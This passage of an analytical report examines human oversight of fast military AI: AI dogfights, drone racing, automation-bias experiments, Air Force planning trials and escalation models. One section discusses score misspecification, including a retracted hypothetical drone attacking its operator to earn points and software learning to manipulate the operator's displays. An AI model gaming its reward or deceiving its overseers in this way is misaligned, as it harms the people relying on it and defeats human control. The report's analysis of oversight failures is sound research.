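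If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off, though they never needed to during the dogfights. A pilot who waited until the closest point to judge whether the software had made a mistake would have had almost no time to act, so much of the protection came from limits the team had set beforehand. Shield AI mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, with the fight called off if either aircraft broke them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in September 2024 engineers also used the X-62A to test runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller near a safety limit. In that test, though, a human pilot supplied the commands.

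Over the programme's 21 flights there were more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, which Kohler (2024) attributes to the team in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Engineers made the changes between flights, sometimes within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, so the figure does not mean that the jet rewrote its own software in the air. It also does not measure learning, which changes the numbers in a network rather than its lines of code.

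Shield AI describes one such change. Test pilots noticed that the software closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says that later flights were more precise and safer. Retraining this quickly depended on a pilot who could recognise the fault and engineers who could respond before the next flight, and a front-line unit may not have either.

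Nobody has published who won. Officials withheld the win-loss ratio on "national security" grounds, and Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE, told reporters that the question did not capture the nuance of the testing. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that the AI won "routinely" given how DARPA had structured the test. He did not say whether he meant the live flights or simulations. Before its software flew, Shield AI expected it to achieve a kill rate above 90% from attacking positions and a death rate below 10% from defensive ones. These were the vendor's entry requirements and do not show who won in flight. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024.

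In the flights, the software still had largely perfect information. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the experimental test pilot Gregory Search notes that the opponent's aircraft supplied the data, so the software on the X-62A did not have to find it with sensors. The program may have received fewer than 100 numbers about the other aircraft, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second, with false alarms and dropouts. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can control a real fighter in flight, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against an opponent trying to avoid detection.

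### Narrowing the gap between simulator and reality

A simulator's physics is slightly wrong, and it usually gives a program cleaner information than sensors do. A program trained in it can come to depend on both the faulty physics and the clean information. Small errors also build up, because each control setting changes the situation in which the program chooses the next one. Lockheed's team saw this in simulation when it moved a trained network to a different type of graphics processor. The network's outputs changed by about one part in a million, and at 50 decisions a second this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the surplus decimal places.

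Real air behaves less regularly than simulated air, so developers usually measure how the simulator's predictions differ from real flight and add those differences to the simulator. The clearest published case is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of Swift against three human champions. Human drone racers wear headsets that show the view from an onboard camera and steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Swift flew with its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

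The researchers first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator. They then had a simulator-trained policy fly the real track while cameras around the room recorded exactly where the drone was. They compared the drone's true position with the position its own sensors reported, and its true motion with the motion the simulator predicted. If the simulator predicted an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and the drone actually accelerated at 18.5, for example, the correction for that situation would be −1.5. The motion errors were largely repeatable, so a fixed correction worked, but the sensor errors were partly random and needed a model that produced similar random errors. The researchers added the motion correction and the sensor error model to the simulator and trained the policy further.

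Each champion had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Each race was three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| All three | 25 | 15 |

Swift won 15 races and lost 10. If it were only as good as its opponents, it would do at least that well about one time in five, so the races show that Swift was at the champions' level but not that it was above it. Its best race time, half a second faster than any human's, is more impressive. Swift lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower.

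The experiment also suggests that a method that wins in a simulator with perfect information may lose outdoors. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with conventional methods that calculate a path in advance and follow it. With simplified physics and exact knowledge of the drone's position, those methods did as well as Swift or better, but their performance collapsed when the physics and sensing became realistic.

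Swift's corrections were specific to the track, drone and sensors they came from, and its gate detector could fail if the lighting changed. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, while the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew. An armed force can and should measure its own aircraft in this way, but it can't make practice flights over enemy territory with cameras set up around the area.

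### Races and flights since 2025

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera. The organisers, not the researchers, set the course and supplied the drones, so the result is a better test than Swift's of whether the method works outside its inventors' laboratory. The drone still flew through known gates against opponents who were not trying to deceive it.

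The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur software in a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights covered combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft manoeuvre for position many kilometres apart and fire missiles. Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to shoot, and the pilot could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Air forces buy the Gripen E, whereas there is only one X-62A.

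The next step is uncrewed aircraft. The U.S. Air Force wants more than a thousand "Collaborative Combat Aircraft", uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026 one of the prototypes, the General Atomics YFQ-42A, flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace and followed commands from a person on the ground. The flight tested whether an outside supplier's software could run a combat drone under human direction. It did not involve a dogfight, so it does not show how a learned policy would do against a human pilot.

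### Reaction time, precision and tactics

The machines had at least three advantages, and human control affects them differently. People who discuss these results often attribute them to speed. Kendall drew the strongest conclusion at that December 2023 event: "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He argued that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do something that AI does in a microsecond. If speed were the whole explanation, any human approval step would remove the advantage.

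Reaction time is the easiest to measure. Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert drone pilots took 220 on average. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels five metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also left the starting podium an average of 120 milliseconds earlier than the human pilots. But the dogfights don't fit Kendall's explanation very well. A Heron engineer quoted by Aviation Today (2020) said that the winning program adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most of its rivals seemed to do so about fifty times a second. Ten commands a second is far slower than one every microsecond, and above some rate, deciding more often evidently did not help.

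The same engineer thought smoother control was part of what made Heron's program better, because the program needed a path that would keep the opponent in its sights over the next few seconds. An Air Force commentator at the event called the program's aim "superhuman". At 3,000 feet, an aim that is one degree off misses by about 52 feet, slightly more than the length of an F-16. This precision depends on knowing where the opponent is, so it is the advantage that real sensors would reduce most. Swift was precise in another way, with lap times that were faster on average and less variable than the humans'.

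It is harder to establish that the software found new tactics. Pressman (2020) reports that Banger said during the match, "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working." Heron's program flew straight at its opponents, firing, and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots know they could do this, but Air Force training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other. Banger began the match by following his training, while the software had no such rule. The tactic's apparent novelty was thus partly due to this difference in rules, combined with aim good enough to make a head-on shot work.

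Swift's tight turns are a better candidate. In one of the hardest manoeuvres, the humans were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that Swift optimised over a longer stretch of the course, while human pilots plan only about one gate ahead. Swift was less flexible in another respect, since it did not take its opponent into account and flew for the best expected time even when it was far in front and could have slowed down to avoid a crash.

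A rematch could separate the three advantages. Giving the software a human's delay would remove the first, adding realistic sensor errors would reduce the second, and imposing the same safety rules on both sides would show how much of the third remained. Until someone publishes such a test, the dogfights do not support the claim that a person in the loop must lose. If most of the advantage is in aim, a person can decide whether to attack and leave the flying and aiming to the machine, as in the Centaur flights. If it is in tactics, people can examine and approve them beforehand. A machine that waits for a person's answer loses only the part of the advantage that comes from reaction time, which matters most in fights that last seconds.

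### When the score leaves something out

Heron's near-collisions are also a documented example of a wrongly specified score. The simulator counted damage from the gun and penalized flying too low. The scoring that Pope and colleagues set out deducted nothing for a near miss or for flying through the wreckage of the aircraft just destroyed. In reality, debris can enter the engine and bring down the winner too, which is one reason for the 500-foot rule. The software therefore got full marks for a tactic that might have destroyed both aircraft. Wiener had warned about this kind of victory on points.

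Adding terms to the score, known as reward shaping, can help, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it often encourages behaviour its designers did not intend and can keep the software from finding better solutions. Lockheed's results show why designers still use it. The team trained one selector on little more than shots made and shots suffered, while the score for the version it entered also covered aiming and altitude. Over 300 test fights, the first had 91 more wins than losses and the second had 134 more. The two versions differed in other ways as well, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

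The best-known story about a badly designed scoring rule describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the U.S. Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission to attack. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as an actual test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

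The thought experiment, in which a drone attacks its operator to earn more points, correctly shows that a score can reward the wrong behaviour, but it leaves out most of the steps by which the drone would learn to do this. The simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone could attack, and strikes without permission would have to earn points. The software would also have to attack the operator by chance during training, often enough for the extra points to reinforce the behaviour. A designer could remove the incentive to attack by awarding points only for strikes the operator had approved. The drone would then gain nothing from killing the operator, but it would still gain if the operator approved strikes more often. If the software also controlled the operator's screen, training could favour displays that made doubtful targets look certain.

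## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

In experiments, people with plenty of time still let a machine's errors through, and they often give up a correct answer because the machine disagrees. This contradicts the decision-window model's assumption that a supervisor who finishes a review in time will catch the error. The experiments are good evidence of why oversight fails, but most of them tested students or members of the public at a screen, so they are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would fail.

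### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose an air-defence system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile. The operator may fail to correct the label for three separate reasons.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. For example, an operator might accept the machine's label for an aircraft without opening an available flight plan that contradicts it. To measure this bias, experimenters deliberately make the machine give wrong advice and count how often people follow it. Psychologists call this mistake an error of commission. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. To detect that error, experimenters have to suppress an alarm that should have sounded.

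Another is **loss of vigilance**. The operator has been watching a quiet screen for a long time and does not notice the label at all. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Experimenters measure the decline by recording, at intervals, the share of real signals that the person reports (*H*) and the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake (*F*). They need both, because someone who reports fewer signals may be seeing less or may just want more evidence before speaking up. A standard measure of how well the person can tell signals from harmless events is

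*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. An operator who catches 90% of signals with 5% false alarms has a *d′* of 2.9. If the operator later catches 70%, still with 5% false alarms, *d′* has dropped to 2.2 and the operator really is seeing less. If false alarms have fallen to 1% as well, *d′* is still about 2.9, and the operator has only become more reluctant to report.

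An operator with **loss of situation awareness** is alert but misunderstands the situation, and may not know, for instance, that a friendly patrol is due back through the sector. Experimenters usually test for this by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens, and asking the operator where each aircraft is, what it is doing and where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. ARI reports that people's understanding of a scene keeps improving for up to about seven seconds before the gains diminish.

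These failures need different remedies. Shorter watches help an operator whose attention lapses, but not one who trusts the label too much. The main military experiments measure only one form of automation bias, errors of commission. They are also short and present every case directly to the participant, so vigilance has little chance to decline.

### Random advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, eight grey images flashed for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant answered again and then chose whether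 to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than they would have by guessing, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was as random as its disagreement.

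In the laboratory, participants who gave way to the robot had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence and were not merely being polite.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Whether the participants reasoned badly depends on what they could have known about the robot. If a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree on a yes-or-no question the probability that the person is right is

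*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

When a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an equally accurate machine, each is right half the time, so deferring to the machine does no harm on average. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person is right in only 22% of disagreements and should defer. If the machine answers at random, the person is right in 72% of disagreements and should keep their own answer.

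The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had to guess *q*. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time. But 12 rounds provide little evidence for that inference. A robot with 90% accuracy would disagree with a 72% accurate person in about four of them, and the random robot disagreed in about six. The participants' mistake was to believe at the start that an unknown machine was so capable. Given that belief, many of their reversals made sense.

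A real crew would usually have some record of its system's accuracy, though that record may no longer apply after a software update. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not try to reproduce military targeting procedures. The experiments show that unearned trust can override a person's own correct judgement, but the 58% and 67% should not be read as forecasts for drone crews.

### Nine countries and a military academy

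*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports a larger experiment, which tested whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others they received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer.

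Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. After receiving advice from an AI, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

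But their curve shows how often people changed their answers, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is good use of advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance. By the formula above, someone that weak at the task should follow any competent adviser. The lower rate of changed answers at the top of the index could therefore mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. One result favours better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice more accurately, at nearly 70% against about 50%.

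For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

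The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but their model provides little evidence for the AI part, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups also answered three years apart, one before ChatGPT was released and the other after.

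Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The counts make this doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the group should have received AI advice in easy rounds about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of these, but random advice would have contradicted the cadets in only about half. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to reject.

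Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study tested cadets, so the researchers call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers, whose habits may differ.

### Hurry, danger and rare errors

The experiments here do not firmly show that automation bias gets worse as decision times shrink, although ARI treats this as established. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with better-hidden aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time alone is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test of time pressure in pathology, where software helps people assess images of tissue. Pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the bias more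 damaging to performance. The researchers say the way they simulated the pressure may explain why the frequency did not change.

Error counts also cannot distinguish people who had no time to check from those who had time but didn't bother. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to record whether each person opened the evidence that contradicted the machine. Experiments can put participants under time pressure with a countdown, but cannot ethically expose them to being shot at, so evidence on behaviour under fire has to come from real events, such as those involving Patriot missile crews in 2003.

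Rare errors are even harder to study. In these experiments the machine's advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than anyone would accept in a weapon. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system get a thousand contacts right has good reason to trust it on the next one.

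A more accurate machine can still lead to fewer mistakes overall, even if its supervisor accepts a larger share of its errors. If a machine is wrong in 50 cases out of 100 and its supervisor accepts 18% of those errors, nine get through. If a better machine is wrong in one case out of 100 and its supervisor accepts 80% of its errors, an average of 0.8 get through per 100 cases. The second arrangement is much safer, but nearly all the improvement comes from the machine. Its supervisor catches only 20% of the remaining errors, and so gives an armed force little additional protection.

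Measuring directly how well people catch a machine's rare errors would take a long time. If the machine makes one error in every thousand cases, a participant must review 20,000 cases to encounter 20 errors, which is about 56 hours of continuous work at ten seconds a case. Researchers raise the error rate to make the experiment feasible, but this removes the long run of successes that makes a real crew complacent.

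### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI with serving personnel in a series of events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in 2025. Operators and software had to produce "courses of action", or plans for tasks such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

After the first event, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. For the second, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports, citing Major General Robert Claude, that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and had subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the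 weather. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He partly blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to build their tools.

The U.S. Department of War's official account of the same event was more favourable. The department described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but it also reported a case in which only 70% of recommendations were valid and said that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Both accounts can be right if the human plans were often flawed too.

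Henley (2026), an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines in the third event worked up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Six industry teams and one Air Force team supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part.

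The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Henley does not say who the judges were, what counted as valid, how many operators and plans the percentages cover, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The colonel in charge said the software took less than a minute, and cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95% of the time, not 90%.

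The comparison is also between the best machine and typical people. Suppose seven systems each produced valid plans 80% of the time and the judges marked 20 plans from each. The best of the seven would score about 91% on average by luck alone. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but it makes 97% a poor guide to what an ordinary system would achieve. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. This may have made mistakes of the kind Claude described harder to expose.

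The main limitation of these figures for human oversight is that they measure how well people and machines write plans, not how well people catch bad ones. At the second event, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 50 hours to check 6,000 solutions, and if 97% were valid, 180 would be bad. Commanders would look at only a few, and the software that ranks the plans would largely determine which ones.

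Henley reports that the operators' trust grew during the third event. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The Air Force presents the growing trust as a success, and it may be one, but operators developing automation bias would describe the experience in much the same way as operators who trust good software. The Air Force could tell the two apart by mixing flawed plans in with sound ones and counting how many the operators catch. It has had further chances to run this test. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported plans for three more events in 2026, and Henley (2026) described one of the later events in September.

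### What reduces over-reliance

A common proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn used this procedure, as did Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Neither team had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so their results do not show how much the procedure helps. The time it adds is easier to estimate. Participants in the aircraft task had up to ten seconds for the first judgement. If a supervisor spends ten seconds on this before a 30-second review, they can handle 90 cases an hour instead of 120. When a decision is due within ten seconds, the time runs out before the advice appears.

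Some evidence from outside the military supports independent checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the software's advice and verify it for themselves. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how much this helps or how long it takes. They also warn that the software's explanations may increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

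Labels that describe a machine's reliability take almost no time to read, and their effect has been measured. In some rounds of the aircraft task, participants read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the stronger label and 4.6% with the weaker one. The label made little difference to the matched civilians, who changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials. The advice was equally unreliable under both labels, so the cadets who responded to them were responding to false information, although Kahn and colleagues see the response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A label helps people judge how far to trust a machine only if it is true, and one based on tests in summer may be false by December.

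People reversed their decisions after the machine disagreed almost as often when it seemed less human. The rate fell from 67.9% to 65.1% when Holbrook and colleagues replaced their talking humanoid robot with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

**Training** is the remedy armed forces choose most readily. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend it along with better design and procedures, based on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of training because the cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy. Practice on the machine's actual failures is more specific, but a software update can make its lessons out of date, as happened in Bansal and colleagues' sorting game. Instructors therefore have to repeat such training when the software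 changes, and they need to know where the new version fails.

**Forced delay** has the clearest drawback and the weakest evidence. ARI cites no trial of its proposed five-second minimum. Experiments by Holbrook and colleagues suggest why waiting may not be enough. Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone, so they couldn't use the extra time to check it. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was still visible and people resisted wrong advice much better, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. An air-defence operator who sees only the word "hostile" also has nothing to check. Five more seconds will help only if the screen also shows the track, altitude or flight plan that could prove the label wrong.

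## Models and war games of two fast machines facing each other

A compulsory pause before each attack, such as the five seconds that ARI proposes, does an armed force little harm if its opponent pauses too, but may make it lose the fight if the opponent doesn't. Two states can therefore both remove people from decisions to attack even though each would prefer that neither did.

### The delegation game

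Suppose two rivals, Red and Blue, each choose whether a person must approve every attack or whether to delegate attacks to software. If only one side delegates, its speed gains it *s* points and costs the slower side the same. Each side that delegates also creates a risk of accidental war, which costs both sides *c* points, because both would have to fight it. With *s* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Red's first:

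| | Blue approves | Blue delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Red approves** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **Red delegates** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If Blue approves, Red gets 2 by delegating and 0 by approving. If Blue delegates, Red gets −2 by delegating and −4 by approving. Red does better by delegating in either case, and so does Blue. Mutual delegation is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each side then gets −2, although each would get 0 if both approved, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

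Some statements by officers and analysts fit this logic. In May 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, said of AI competition with China, "We’re in a race, and we’ll win" (Defense One, 2025). He was calling for faster use of AI in general, not for an end to human approval. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and now director of studies at CNAS, described the pressure on rivals: "They have to go faster to keep up."

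The result changes when speed brings little advantage, because in this game a side gains by delegating only if *s* is greater than *c*. With *s* at 0.5, a side that delegates alone gets −0.5. Approving is then better whatever the other side does, so in equilibrium both sides approve and each gets 0. Mine hunting and planning strikes days ahead are probably closer to this case than missile defence is.

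In an intermediate case, the faster side gains a little, say 0.5, but the slower side loses heavily, say 3, with *c* still at 1. Each side then does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both approve and one in which both delegate. Let *p* be Red's estimate of the probability that Blue has delegated. Approving gives Red an average of −4*p*, and delegating gives it −0.5(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, so delegating is better once *p* exceeds 0.2. Even a government that wanted to keep human approval would have a reason to skip it if it thought the chance that the other side had delegated was more than one in five.

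Verification can remove that suspicion and can also sustain restraint in the original game. Suppose each side promises to keep humans approving attacks for as long as the other does, and can detect a violation with probability *q*, early enough to delegate to machines too before it suffers any loss. A side that cheats gets 2 if undetected and −2 if detected, which averages 2 − 4*q*. It therefore loses on average when *q* is above one half. If the speed advantage rises from 3 to 9, detection has to work more than 80% of the time to make cheating a losing choice.

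That is hard to achieve with software. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a setting that an operator can change after the inspectors leave. Any proposed treaty that relies on human approval has to address this. The payoffs here are invented, and real governments don't know *s* or *c* with any confidence before a war.

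### Speed and stability

Political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose aircraft-recognition experiments measured automation bias, examined the wider consequences of autonomous weapons in "When Speed Kills" (2019). He focused on their greater operating speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an introduction to a talk on the same subject, lists the outcomes he considers, including arms races, crisis instability and wartime escalation.

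A crisis is unstable when each side thinks it would do better by striking first. Speed can add to this instability because a side fighting at machine speed may win or lose sooner, as Horowitz said in remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that expects to have weeks to recover from a surprise attack has time to wait for better information. Waiting is much more dangerous if it could lose most of its air force in an afternoon. Horowitz also expected leaders to be more willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive an attack.

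In a separate paper on nuclear stability, Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green (2019) add automation bias to the dangers. Officers who must fight at machine speed may accept a false warning because they have no time to question it. This is the supervisor's problem from the window model, but here it affects relations between states.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of when one state's defences frighten another. In this account, the danger is greatest when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Sacks argues that American and Chinese secrecy about autonomous weapons pushes the two countries towards that situation. For example, a drone swarm meant to protect an island may look to the other side like one meant to seize it.

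### The flash war

A flash war is an exchange between automated systems that escalates before leaders can intervene. For example, two forces might use software that answers every hostile act with one that is 10% stronger. At one response a day, the hostile acts double in strength in about a week, so diplomats have time to call each other and stop the escalation. At two responses a second, the same 10% overreaction doubles their strength in under four seconds, which is too fast for a person to stop.

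Speed alone does not cause the spiral. If each response were 10% weaker than the last, the exchange would die out, and faster machines would end it sooner. But neither side can find out beforehand whether an exchange will escalate or die out. Each can test its software against a simulated enemy, but rivals are unlikely to share their real systems for a trial. Retraining on either side could also change the outcome.

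Scharre compares this danger with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. A five-second halt in an important futures market helped stop the fall. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, American stock markets then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which suspend trading when a price becomes extremely volatile. A rule might stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. People can then check whether the price reflects real news or a fault.

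The exchange can do this because every trade passes through it and every trader has accepted its rules. A halt stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody gains by continuing to trade. Opposing armies have no such exchange, and Scharre warns in an article republished by CNAS (2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes. An army can install a circuit breaker in its own weapons, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends for military AI. That would help with a fault on its own side, such as a recogniser that suddenly reports hundreds of targets. But an army that pauses while the enemy's machines keep firing is in the position of the slower side in the delegation game.

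### RAND's war game

The best-known attempt to play out such a conflict is *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND. Its war game was set in a future East Asia dominated by China, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

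Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes a war game move by move. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, to little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. At its AI's direction, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft.

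Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalls. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Sasakawa's account gives more weight to two other causes: the United States could not tell what China's machine-directed blockade meant, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed craft at little risk. In that account, the sinking of the submarine, which changed the game most, was a deliberate response to behaviour the allies had decided was unacceptable. The game is therefore better evidence that machines can confuse signals between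 governments than that speed alone starts wars.

RAND also compared how the two sides combined people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and exposed machines to danger, while China relied more on machine decisions and exposed more people. RAND considers the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, but it left the initiative with China. A defence ministry could read that result as a reason to delegate more decisions to machines. Players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve, since a threat is harder to withdraw when a weapon will fire without human approval. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

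A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or left the submarine alone, and people taking turns cannot reproduce an exchange that lasts milliseconds. Repeated games that vary one condition at a time would be more informative. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games of this kind, held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. However, they varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how fast the rival's weapons acted.

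### Language models in simulated crises

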